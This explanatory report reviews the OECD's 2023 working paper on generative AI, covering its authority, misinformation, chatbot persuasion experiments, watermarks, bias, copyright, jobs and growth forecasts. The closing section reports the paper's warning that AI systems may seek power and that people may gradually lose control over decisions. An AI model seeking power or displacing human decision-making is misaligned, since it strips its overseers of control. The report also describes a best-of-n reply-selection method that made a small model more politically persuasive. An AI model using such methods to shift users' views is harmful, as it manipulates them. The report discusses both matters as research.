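# The OECD's 2023 paper "Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence"

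## What the OECD published in 2023 and what authority it has

*Initial policy considerations for generative artificial intelligence* is a 39-page working paper by Philippe Lorenz, Karine Perset and Jamie Berryhill, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on 18 September 2023. It covers generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio, video or code in response to a prompt, and the policy problems that come with it. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT less than ten months earlier, and OECD countries were still debating whether they needed laws specifically for AI.

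The OECD published two other texts on the subject that year. *AI language models* (2023), the April report, deals with the systems behind chatbots. *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), the G7 report, supported talks among the G7 group of large economies. The three are easy to mix up because Perset helped write both the April report and the September paper, and Berryhill reviewed the April report before co-writing the September paper. The OECD itself confused them in its 2024 report to ministers, which describes the September paper as a study of language models and cites the April report as the source. The difference matters because the three texts do not have the same people behind them, and "the OECD says" can mean anything from three authors' reading of the evidence to a text that dozens of governments have endorsed.

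### How the OECD influences policy

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris, founded in 1961, with 38 member countries. According to its guide to its legal instruments, its Council, on which every member has a seat, can adopt two main kinds of formal act. Decisions bind every member that does not abstain. Recommendations are not legally binding, but they carry a political commitment, and governments that adhere to one are expected to do their best to carry it out. The OECD's standard on AI, usually called the OECD AI Principles, is a Recommendation.

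Much of the OECD's influence comes from comparing national policies. Twice a year, national officials report their AI policies to the OECD, which publishes them in a database. By January 2024 the database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's five-year report to ministers on the Principles (OECD, 2024).

On 8 November 2023 the OECD Council adopted a new definition of an "AI system". Among other changes, it added "content" to the outputs such a system can generate, alongside predictions, recommendations and decisions, to make clear that the definition covers generative AI. The European Union used the updated definition in its AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights body, used it in its convention on AI. The Act is binding law and the convention binds the states that join it, so the OECD's definition, which has no legal force itself, now helps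 determine what both apply to.

That is good evidence of influence, because anyone can compare the wording. The 2024 report's broader claim that governments are putting the Principles into practice rests largely on those governments' self-reports to the OECD. Some of them also said the Principles were too general to turn easily into practical measures.

### Where the three documents stand

The OECD's catalogue labels the September paper a working paper, which has the least authority of the OECD's usual publications. Authors sign their working papers, and by convention the views in them are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the organisation or its members. The September paper was the first in a new series, the OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers, which includes both policy papers and working papers. The 2024 report to ministers cites it under its three authors' names and the other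 two documents under the OECD's name.

A report that a committee has approved carries more weight. OECD staff, known as the Secretariat, wrote the April report in consultation with government delegates to the Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance. The working party's parent body, the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, approved and declassified the report on 10 March 2023 by written procedure, without meeting to discuss it. Such approval lets the OECD publish an analysis in its own name but does not commit any government to act on it.

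The Secretariat evidently kept editing the report after the committee approved it, because the published text discusses OpenAI's model GPT-4, which was released on 14 March, four days after the approval. For the report, the OECD interviewed staff at DeepMind, Meta and Hugging Face, all of which build or distribute language models. It also took written contributions from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and from officials in Japan, Korea, the United States and several other countries.

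The G7 report's authority is harder to judge, but it is probably close to that of the April report and well below that of a Recommendation. The OECD catalogues it simply as a "report". The G7's leaders had called for a stocktaking of generative AI, and their governments supplied much of the material by answering a questionnaire. The report is therefore a better guide than the September paper to what those governments thought. However, answering the questionnaire did not mean agreeing to a policy, and the OECD calls the results a "snapshot in time" from the first half of 2023.

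The order of events in 2023 was as follows:

- **13 April:** the OECD publishes the April report.
- **May:** G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, begin the Hiroshima AI Process, their talks on generative AI, and call for a stocktaking.
- **31 May:** specialists meet online for the OECD's *Expert Roundtable on Generative AI* (2023).
- **7 September:** the OECD publishes the G7 report.
- **18 September:** the OECD publishes the September paper.

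### The technology as a reader of 2023 met it

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The OECD's *As language models and generative AI take the world by storm*, a post that accompanied the April report, describes such models as statistical predictors of the next word. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word:

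p(next word | all the words before it)

The software picks a word, or often a piece of a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it has a sentence or an essay. During training, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its parameters, the numerical values inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in that text. This training favors likely text, which can be false. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has more than 170 billion parameters. The April report attributes the rise of models this large to the Transformer, a 2017 design that shortens training by processing the words of a passage in parallel instead of one after another.

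Language models are one branch of generative AI, alongside systems for images, sound and video. The terminology was not yet settled at the time, and the April report's executive summary calls language models "a form of" generative AI, while a later chapter calls them the closest thing to generative AI yet achieved. *Generative AI Issues*, an explanatory OECD web page, says the technology arrived in 2018 with deepfakes (realistic but fabricated pictures or recordings of people) and became famous worldwide in 2022 with image generators and ChatGPT.

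A model trained only to continue text makes a poor assistant. It may follow a question with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers address this partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. Usually, people compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the better ones. The developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF. The result depends on who the raters are and on their instructions. The OECD's summary of the September paper mentions RLHF in connection with bias.

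The April 2023 report describes the use of these systems at the time as passive question answering. It leaves open whether powerful models should be able to send emails or make purchases themselves.

### The AI Principles and the April report

The April report assesses all this against the Principles, which are set out in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD Council adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019, after preparatory work by a group of more than 50 experts, and the G20 drew its own AI principles from it a month later. By December 2023 the 38 OECD members and eight other countries, among them Brazil, Singapore and Ukraine, had adhered to it. It contains ten principles: five values for everyone involved with AI, numbered 1.1 to 1.5, and five policy recommendations to governments, numbered 2.1 to 2.5. The Council revised the text on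 3 May 2024, largely because of generative AI.

| Heading in 2019 | Main change in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Explicit mention of environmental sustainability |
| 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness | New heading that names the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and privacy; new text on false content and on misuse |
| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | More detail on what to disclose, including a system's capabilities and limitations |
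| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Means to override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm |
| 1.5 Accountability | Traceability and risk management, moved here from 1.4; responsible business conduct |
| 2.1 Investing in AI research and development | Same heading |
| 2.2 Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI | New heading: an "inclusive AI-enabling ecosystem" |
| 2.3 Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI | New heading that adds "interoperable governance", meaning rules that work together across borders |
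| 2.4 Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation | Same heading |
| 2.5 International co-operation for trustworthy AI | Same heading |

The policy chapter of the April report goes through the ten Principles in order and places each concern about language models under one of them. It puts energy use under Principle 1.1, for instance, because that Principle includes protecting natural environments.

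The OECD's treatment of false content is an example of this method. The OECD distinguishes misinformation, which people spread without intent to harm, from disinformation, which people create to deceive. It puts both under Principle 1.2, whose 2019 wording lists dignity, privacy, fairness and labour rights, among other things, but does not mention false content. The OECD connects false content to the Principle through the phrase "democratic values", arguing that language models let people produce convincing falsehoods cheaply and that these can damage public trust in democratic institutions. Thirteen months after the report was published, the Council added misinformation and disinformation to the same Principle, along with a reminder to respect freedom of expression.

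This arrangement ties each concern to something governments had already endorsed, which helps officials justify proposals. But a list of values doesn't show which risks are likely or severe, so a well-documented problem can appear under the same heading as a speculative one. The April report also prints a list by DeepMind researchers that sorts risks by type of harm, but does not organise the chapter around it. In a 2024 report, the OECD concluded that the Principles, which are its own standard, had proved a "relevant and comprehensive framework" for analysing generative AI, but it also proposed expanding the framework to cover false content and misuse.

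### What the September paper set out to do

The September paper had a small part in that revision. In its case for adding privacy to the heading of Principle 1.2, the 2024 report cites Lorenz and colleagues for the point that privacy was among the main concerns about generative AI. Its next paragraph, on false content, repeats a sentence from their abstract almost word for word. The 2024 report also cites the G7's priorities, the EU's AI Act and American guidance on AI risk, so the change might well have been made without the September paper. Still, a working paper can matter when officials use its reasons, and sometimes its wording, to draft a formal text.

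The paper's modest stated aim is to "inform these policy considerations and support decision makers in addressing them". The OECD's summary is more urgent and calls for policy action before the known problems become widespread. It also calls for ways to monitor and verify AI-generated content, but it does not recommend any specific law.

According to that summary, the paper has five themes. The first is speed, as companies are developing generative AI and people are adopting it very quickly. The second is the quality of information, because millions of people use these tools every day although they are not yet reliable sources. On intellectual property, the paper discusses whether developers may train models on copyrighted work without permission, and who, if anyone, owns what the models produce. On labour markets, it says that generative AI may affect jobs on a different scale from earlier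 automation because it can now do non-routine mental work. The last theme is the longer-term future, including the disputed possibility that AI systems will begin to seek power and that people will gradually lose control over decisions.

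## Reviews of research and law on false content, bias and copyright

The OECD based its discussion of false content, bias and copyright on other people's research and the law as of 2023. Researchers and courts have since tested many of its claims.

### Cheap falsehoods and the usual defences

The April report argues that a language model can write a plausible false article in seconds, that image generators can make false pictures just as quickly, and that people may not be able to tell the results from real ones. The OECD concluded that fact checking, detection tools and media literacy would struggle against deception on that scale. The report doesn't explain why, but a fact-checker may need hours to check a claim that took seconds to write. Better models also leave fewer of the traces that detection tools look for, and less of the clumsy wording that some readers have learned to notice.

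The report covers in much less detail whether such content changes people's minds. It cites earlier OECD work for its definitions, then two EU-funded projects that used AI to detect false news. Fandango looked for wording typical of fake stories. GoodNews scored stories by how they spread, since fake ones tend to collect far more shares than likes on Facebook. The report also mentions, as a policy option, a possible "Global Challenge on Digital Trust" to encourage people to invent better defences.

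Few other papers had measured the effects either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted 86 papers on generative AI's effects, of which only nine claimed to measure impact, all through one-off laboratory experiments on narrow topics.

Later work supports the claim about cost. In March 2025 the EU's diplomatic service judged that generative AI makes foreign information manipulation easier and cheaper, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Background Report AI workstream* (2026) finds that detection and response are still slow by comparison. The claim that cheaper falsehoods change beliefs or votes is more contested.

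### The case that election fears were overblown

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that generative AI influenced the elections of 2023 and 2024 far less than people had predicted. They say extra false content matters only if it reaches people, holds their attention and persuades them. They see attention as the main limit, because voters already see more political messages than they can absorb. Demand is also a limit, because the people who read the most false news mostly go looking for it and could already find plenty online.

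They also doubt that better fakes would make misinformation much more effective. A misleading caption on a real photograph is often enough to deceive people. Viewers also judge a video largely by who posted it, so they trust a blurry clip from the BBC more than a sharp one from a stranger.

The essay also cites older research on campaigning. A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, zero effect on Americans' choices in general elections. A separate trial that showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months found only a minimal effect.

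This is a strong reason to doubt that a flood of false text would swing a national election by itself. It is less relevant to slower damage, such as people losing confidence in genuine recordings, for which *Don't Panic (Yet)* reports only scattered evidence. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) agree that no catastrophe occurred in 2024 but warn against mistaking that for stability. Unlike advertisements, chatbots can answer a voter's objections. Human canvassers can too, but when the researchers who did the meta-analysis ran nine field experiments on personal contact, the average effect was again zero.

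### Chatbots as persuaders

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across conditions, they moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In one experiment, the researchers contacted participants again a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

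Chatbots persuaded people mainly by making many checkable claims. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which had worried many commentators, added less than half a point.

Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the share fell as the models became more persuasive. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share was 62% under the facts-and-evidence instruction and 78% under the others. The errors don't seem to have caused the increase in persuasion, since telling another model to invent facts produced more false claims but no significant gain in persuasion. That complicates the OECD's concern, because a chatbot can shift opinion with selected,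 mostly true claims that a fact-checker would have little reason to dispute.

In the same experiments, the researchers had a small open model draft at least twelve replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial system. Safeguards at a few big companies would not stop someone from using this method.

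Effects were smaller when Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in experiments described in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The American experiment had 2,306 participants, and PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* puts the shift there at nearly four points out of 100. In all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for candidates on the right. Vargiu and Nai (2025) single out this imbalance as a concern in their *Nature* commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

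People may not act on the opinions they report on a scale, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. A campaign might therefore gain more by using such a chatbot to mobilise supporters than to convert opponents.

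Whether chatbots persuade better than humans depends on the setting. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and prepared in advance. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points. The advantage came from volume, as the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had since received extra coaching. By contrast, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,267 people in which a chatbot did no better than a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. Advertisements are also easier to show to millions of people.

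Much of this evidence comes from people who were paid to take part in a conversation, so Simon and Altay's point about attention still holds. It applies less to the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already consult every week, sometimes about politics. The companies that run those chatbots, or anyone able to change the chatbots' instructions, would already have an audience.

### How labels and provenance marks work

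According to the OECD's summary, the September paper proposes addressing false content by monitoring and verifying what AI systems produce. The summary also mentions limits on use but doesn't specify a technique. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Synthetic Content Report* (2024) lists the main options, including watermarks, provenance records, visible labels and detection software.

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI system adds as it generates content. In a simple version for text, the developer secretly marks half of the vocabulary and makes the model slightly more likely to use those words. Ordinary writing of 200 words would contain about 100 marked ones. A text with 140 is almost certainly watermarked, since chance would produce that many less than once in ten million tries. But if someone rewrites half the words, the expected count drops to about 120. Ordinary writing reaches that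 count by chance about three times in a thousand, so a school that flagged every essay with 120 or more marked words would accuse some innocent pupils.

A provenance record is a signed record that a camera or image generator attaches to a file, with details of the file's origin and later edits. The signature shows whether anyone has tampered with the record. But the record is easy to lose, because screenshots don't preserve it and some websites remove it when they process an upload. Most genuine pictures never had one, so a missing record doesn't prove anything about whether a picture is genuine. Visible labels depend on people's willingness to apply them, and someone running a disinformation campaign will not do so. People who run open models on their own computers can usually switch a watermark off.

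Even a perfect label would show only that a machine made the content, not whether it is true. Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and many shifted their views anyway. Labels are more useful against impersonation, where the deception is passing off a fabricated recording as real.

### Models trained on model output

The April report also warns that false or poor content could harm later AI systems. Text generated by models ends up online, developers collect it to train new models, and the new models learn the old ones' mistakes. The OECD gives machine translation as an example, since bad translations lower the quality of the text available in a language. It calls the result a possible "vicious cycle". The OECD's explanatory web page *Risks and Unknowns* lists the same problem among near-term risks.

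Errors are only part of the mechanism, because rare material can also disappear. Take an invented example in which one sentence in 1,000 uses a particular dialect word. A model that has learned this frequency perfectly then writes 1,000 sentences, and these become the whole training set for its successor. The chance that the word appears in none of them is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

So in more than a third of cases, the word is missing from the successor's training data. The successor then can't produce it, so every later generation lacks it too. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain vast numbers of rare facts and expressions, each of which could be lost in the same way.

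The April report cites no experiment for this. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published one in *Nature* in 2024. They trained language models on the output of earlier models and found that quality fell over the generations as rare material disappeared. In the same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that this collapse largely depends on discarding the original data. When they added model output to the human text instead of replacing it, errors stayed within bounds. With this approach, the dialect word in the example above would remain in the training data as part of the original sentences.

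The OECD was right about the mechanism, but the cycle isn't inevitable. Developers also deliberately train models on filtered model output, and the April report notes that such data can fill gaps in datasets. The practical lesson is to record which text came from people, and provenance marks may prove more useful for this than for detecting deception.

### Bias and how to measure it

The April report's explanation of bias is that models reproduce the stereotypes in their training data, which tends to reflect dominant social groups. It lists six types:

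- **Historical bias:** the data carry over past inequalities.
- **Representation bias:** information is missing, or a sample is too small.
- **Measurement bias:** the model includes variables it should not, or leaves out ones it needs.
- **Methodological and evaluation bias:** developers misuse the measures by which they judge the model.
- **Monitoring bias:** people misread the system's outputs once it is running.
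- **Feedback loops:** a system recommends a few popular items, which makes them more popular still.

The list comes from general OECD work on AI and is better suited to systems that score or recommend than to systems that write. To reduce bias, the paper suggests more balanced training data, checks before release, and audits that use people, statistical measures or other models. It warns that a biased auditing model may hide the bias of the model it audits. It also says that models with more parameters are less prone to bias from omitted variables, which is less convincing because adding parameters does not supply missing information about a group.

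One measure that the report names without defining is equalised odds. A system satisfies it if people who deserve a positive decision have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to, and if the same holds for people who do not deserve one:

P(accepted | qualified, group A) = P(accepted | qualified, group B)

P(accepted | unqualified, group A) = P(accepted | unqualified, group B)

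Suppose that a company uses a model to screen job applicants. The figures are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and accepted | 40 (80%) | 12 (60%) |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 80 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 10 (20%) | 8 (10%) |

The model fails on both counts. To pass, it would have to accept 16 of the 20 qualified applicants in group B and 16 of the 80 unqualified ones. It would then accept 32 people from group B and 50 from group A, so equalised odds does not mean equal acceptance rates. Only half of those accepted from group B would be qualified, compared with four-fifths from group A, and some people would call that unfair too. The calculation also assumes that the company knows who is qualified. If past managers judged this with prejudice, the table already includes their bias. A chatbot's essay contains no accept-or-reject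 decision, so an auditor has to construct one before using the measure.

The OECD's summary of the September paper adds that RLHF, training based on human raters' preferences, helps systems perpetuate discriminatory content. It links to an explainer of the method but gives no measurement of this effect. The claim seems at odds with the April report, which describes human trainers teaching ChatGPT to give better answers and presents RLHF as part of a safer chatbot from DeepMind.

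Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may remove open insults while leaving subtler prejudice in place, or teach the model the raters' own blind spots, because raters reward what they notice. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models similar statements in African American English and standard American English and asked about the speakers. The models matched the African American English speakers with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. Training on human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable but had not removed this hidden prejudice. The result supports the claim that RLHF can conceal discrimination, which is weaker than the OECD's claim. It doesn't show that RLHF generally causes discrimination, and the models tested are now several generations old.

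### Copyright in the training data and in the output

The September paper raises separate copyright questions about training without permission and ownership of the output. In 2023 the OECD could answer neither with much confidence. On training, it referred to a May 2020 paper in which the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, asked whether unauthorised training infringes copyright and whether the law should make an exception for it. That paper predates ChatGPT and consists of questions. The OECD added that national laws differ, and noted on its web page that several lawsuits in the United States would set precedents.

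Courts have begun to set those precedents, and the main question is fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors lost because they presented too little evidence of market harm, and the judge said that such training will often be illegal. Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026.

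The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled the other way on 29 September 2026. It held that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, when it trained a competing search tool on them, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026). The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, which limits how much the ruling helps authors. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance. For now, American developers have some legal support for training on lawfully acquired books but good reason to avoid pirated ones.

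The OECD's answer on ownership has held up better. It reported that most jurisdictions do not grant copyright in works an AI system makes autonomously, and suggested that rights might go to someone else, such as the system's programmer. A US appeals court confirmed the first point in March 2025, when it held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a copyrighted work needs a human author. Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the sole author of a picture. The court did not decide whether he could have claimed authorship himself for building and using the machine, because he had given up that argument earlier in the case.

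## Estimates and forecasts on jobs, growth and loss of control

In its summary of the September paper, the OECD reports that about 27% of workers are in the occupations at highest risk of automation from AI, and that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. Both figures come from earlier work, and the OECD left out important conditions on each when it repeated them. The summary also includes a warning that people could gradually lose control to AI systems, but no estimate of how likely that is.

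### How researchers arrived at 27%

The 27% comes from the *OECD Employment Outlook 2023*, the organisation's annual report on labour markets. Green (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and jobs*, a chapter of that report, took it from an OECD working paper by Lassébie and Quintini, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (2022). They built the estimate in five steps:

1. In 2021 they asked AI experts to rate how easily technology could replicate each of 98 skills and abilities.
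2. They looked up how important each skill is to each occupation in O*NET, a US government database of almost 1,000 occupations.
3. They calculated an average rating for each occupation, in which important skills counted for more.
4. They ranked the occupations and classed the top quarter as "highest risk".
5. They worked out what share of each country's workers held those jobs in 2019. The 27% is the average across OECD countries.

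The third step uses a weighted average:

risk = sum of (importance × rating) ÷ sum of importance

Suppose a job needs three skills. Lifting has an importance of 5 and a rating of 3, memorising has 2 and 4, and persuading customers has 3 and 1. The job's risk is (5 × 3 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 1) ÷ 10 = 2.6. If persuasion had an importance of 5 and lifting only 3, the risk would fall to 2.2. Skills that machines handle badly lower a whole occupation's score, even if AI can do other parts of the work.

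The fourth step largely determines the 27% figure. A quarter of occupations will always be in the top quarter, however powerful the technology is, so doubling every rating would not change the result. If every occupation employed the same number of people, the figure would be exactly 25%, so 27% means only that the riskiest occupations employ slightly more people than average. The method is more useful for comparing countries. By this measure, Hungary, the Slovak Republic and the Czech Republic have the highest shares, and Luxembourg, the United Kingdom and Sweden have the lowest.

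The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported a different definition, under which a job is at highest risk if it uses more than 25 skills that experts consider easy to automate. The notes to Green's chapter specify the top quarter rather than a fixed number of skills. Lassébie and Quintini did not expect the jobs at highest risk to disappear, because only 18% to 27% of the skills those jobs require are highly automatable.

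The OECD's *Employment Outlook* also applies the figure to "all automation technologies including AI", not just AI, because factories and offices use technologies such as robots and AI together and researchers can rarely separate their effects. The September summary changed this to risk "from AI". Yet according to the report's press release, the OECD's *Job markets remain tight though inflation is hitting real wages* (2023), the jobs most at risk include those in construction, farming, fishing and forestry, few of which a chatbot could do. Managers and other highly skilled workers are among the least at risk, although AI has advanced most in the mental tasks they perform. Policymakers can therefore learn very little about generative AI from the 27% figure.

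### Why exposure is not job loss

A job's exposure to AI is the overlap between its tasks and the tasks that AI could in theory perform. Green uses the example of a warehouse that automates picking goods from shelves to explain why exposure does not predict employment. The firm needs fewer pickers (the displacement effect). If lower costs lead to lower prices and more orders, it needs more packers and drivers (the productivity effect). It may also need people for the new work of maintaining the machines (the reinstatement effect).

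Suppose a warehouse has ten pickers, ten packers and ten drivers, and automation halves the picking work in each order. If orders rise by 20%, the warehouse needs six pickers, twelve packers and twelve drivers, which is still 30 people. If orders rise by only 10%, it needs 27 or 28. The number of jobs depends on how customers respond to lower prices, which ratings of skills can't measure.

Firms can also take years to reduce their staff. Green cites a Canadian maker of car parts that introduced AI to cut metal moulds and shrank its workforce through planned retirements. Studies available in 2023 had found no significant fall in total employment, but most of their data predated ChatGPT, and Green warns that generative AI might change this.

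### What happened to employment

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed American evidence. The researchers used records from ADP, a payroll company, for a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to language models and followed employment from January 2021 to June 2026.

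Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed group it rose by about 4%, so there is no sign of economy-wide job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, when keeping pace would have meant 110:

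89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81

The study finds a gap of 19%, about half of which reflects growth in less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened steadily since. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Base pay has hardly changed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to support their own work.

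Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Employment in more and less exposed jobs had also diverged during the pandemic. However, the exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and the gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations. The gap also kept growing long after interest rates peaked. AI plausibly caused at least part of it, but how much is unknown.

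Danish evidence points the other way. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to official employment records. They used difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in two groups. If earnings grew by 5% for both chatbot users and comparable non-users, the estimated effect would be zero.

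Humlum and Vestergaard updated the study in March 2026 in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Most employers in the exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives, and workers reported being more productive, but the effects on earnings and hours were still close to zero. Two years on, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects larger than 2%. A revised version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* reports the same for heavy users and for early-career jobs. Some workers did change occupation or take on different tasks.

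The two studies measure different things. A comparison of people who already have jobs can miss people whom firms never hired. But the Danish researchers also compared whole workplaces, where a sharp fall in hiring should have reduced total hours. Their two-year window also ends well before the American data do, but timing can't be the whole explanation, because the American gap was already 15% by July 2025. Denmark may be different, or something other than AI may explain much of the American gap.

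Green's chapter has held up better than the 27% estimate. Green predicted that any job losses would come slowly and that firms would rely more on natural turnover than on dismissals, which fits the American pattern. But the OECD ranked builders and farm workers as most at risk, while the clearest warning so far concerns young people in office jobs.

### What the OECD proposed for workers

According to the September paper's summary, employers should identify skills gaps, train staff and encourage openness to AI, and governments should protect workers' rights and well-being. The summary also mentions preventing anxiety caused by misperceptions. RTÉ reported that three in five workers in an OECD survey of finance and manufacturing feared losing their jobs to AI within ten years. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the later evidence on young workers suggests that not all of this anxiety comes from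 misperceptions.

Green's options are more specific. The first is training, so that workers can use AI or move to jobs that complement it. The second is social dialogue, in which employers consult and negotiate with workers' representatives, for example about moving people to new roles and sharing the gains from automation. Green also suggests changing taxes. Many countries tax labour more heavily than machinery, so a firm may save money by replacing a worker with a machine that is no more productive. Stronger competition policy could help by pushing firms to pass savings on to customers, which increases demand and hiring.

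Consultation mainly protects people who already have jobs. If AI reduces hiring, the people most affected have no employer to consult them and often no union. Apprenticeships or subsidies for first jobs would help them more directly. In the April report, the OECD went further and said governments would have to "experiment with new social models", but the report's executive summary doesn't describe any.

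### The forecast of 7% growth

The summary attributes the 7% to unnamed "recent projections". The figure matches an estimate that Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs published in March 2023 in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*.

They began with 39 types of work activity in O*NET and judged that generative AI could automate 13 of them, up to a difficulty of 4 on a seven-point scale. Working out the interest cost of financing a building is a level 4 task, and analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital is level 6. They excluded jobs that people do mainly outdoors or with their hands. On these assumptions, AI could do a quarter of current work in the United States and 18% worldwide.

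The economists then assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the tasks. These jobs make up about 7% of US employment, a separate figure from the 7% growth forecast. Most of those workers would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive, and most other workers would become more productive with AI's help. Together these effects would raise annual productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points in the United States and 1.4 worldwide for ten years.

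The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With much weaker AI, the American gain falls to 0.3 percentage points a year, and with much stronger AI it rises to 2.9. If adoption takes 20 years instead of ten, the annual gain is about half as large. The economists also don't explain why their total is only 7%, when an extra 1.4% a year for ten years compounds to about 15%. They expect poorer countries to benefit later, which may account for some of the difference.

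The OECD's version left out the important condition that Goldman's ten years begin when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. The September summary refers only to "the next 10 years". Productivity booms began about 20 years after the invention of the electric motor and the personal computer. Goldman's economists considered their estimate too uncertain to include in the bank's baseline forecasts.

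The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a much lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably take over or assist with about 4.6% of work in the US economy within ten years and would cut the cost of that work by about 14%. The gain in productivity is roughly the product of the two:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu estimates a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade, with output rising by around 1% to 1.5%, depending on investment. His estimate is much lower than Goldman's mainly because it counts only tasks firms would find worth automating within the decade and assumes modest savings on each. It leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which could matter more than cheaper office work.

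US output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Goldman had put the recent trend at 1.5%, so the boom it forecast would mean growth of about 3%. Actual growth was between that and the trend plus Acemoglu's estimated gain, but productivity growth varies from year to year for many reasons, and 2.1% was at the low end of the range for the previous two years, so neither forecast has been proved wrong yet. However, both were based on weaker AI than exists in late 2026, when agents can complete software projects well above Goldman's level 4. Acemoglu's figure therefore looks low, unless businesses are slow to use what the technology can do.

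### Power-seeking and collective disempowerment

The September paper's most serious warning is about "emergent behaviours", which are things a model does that its developers neither designed nor expected. The summary gives increased agency and power-seeking as examples and says the subject "remains fiercely debated". It also warns of delayed harms across society and of collective disempowerment, in which people slowly lose the power to make decisions.

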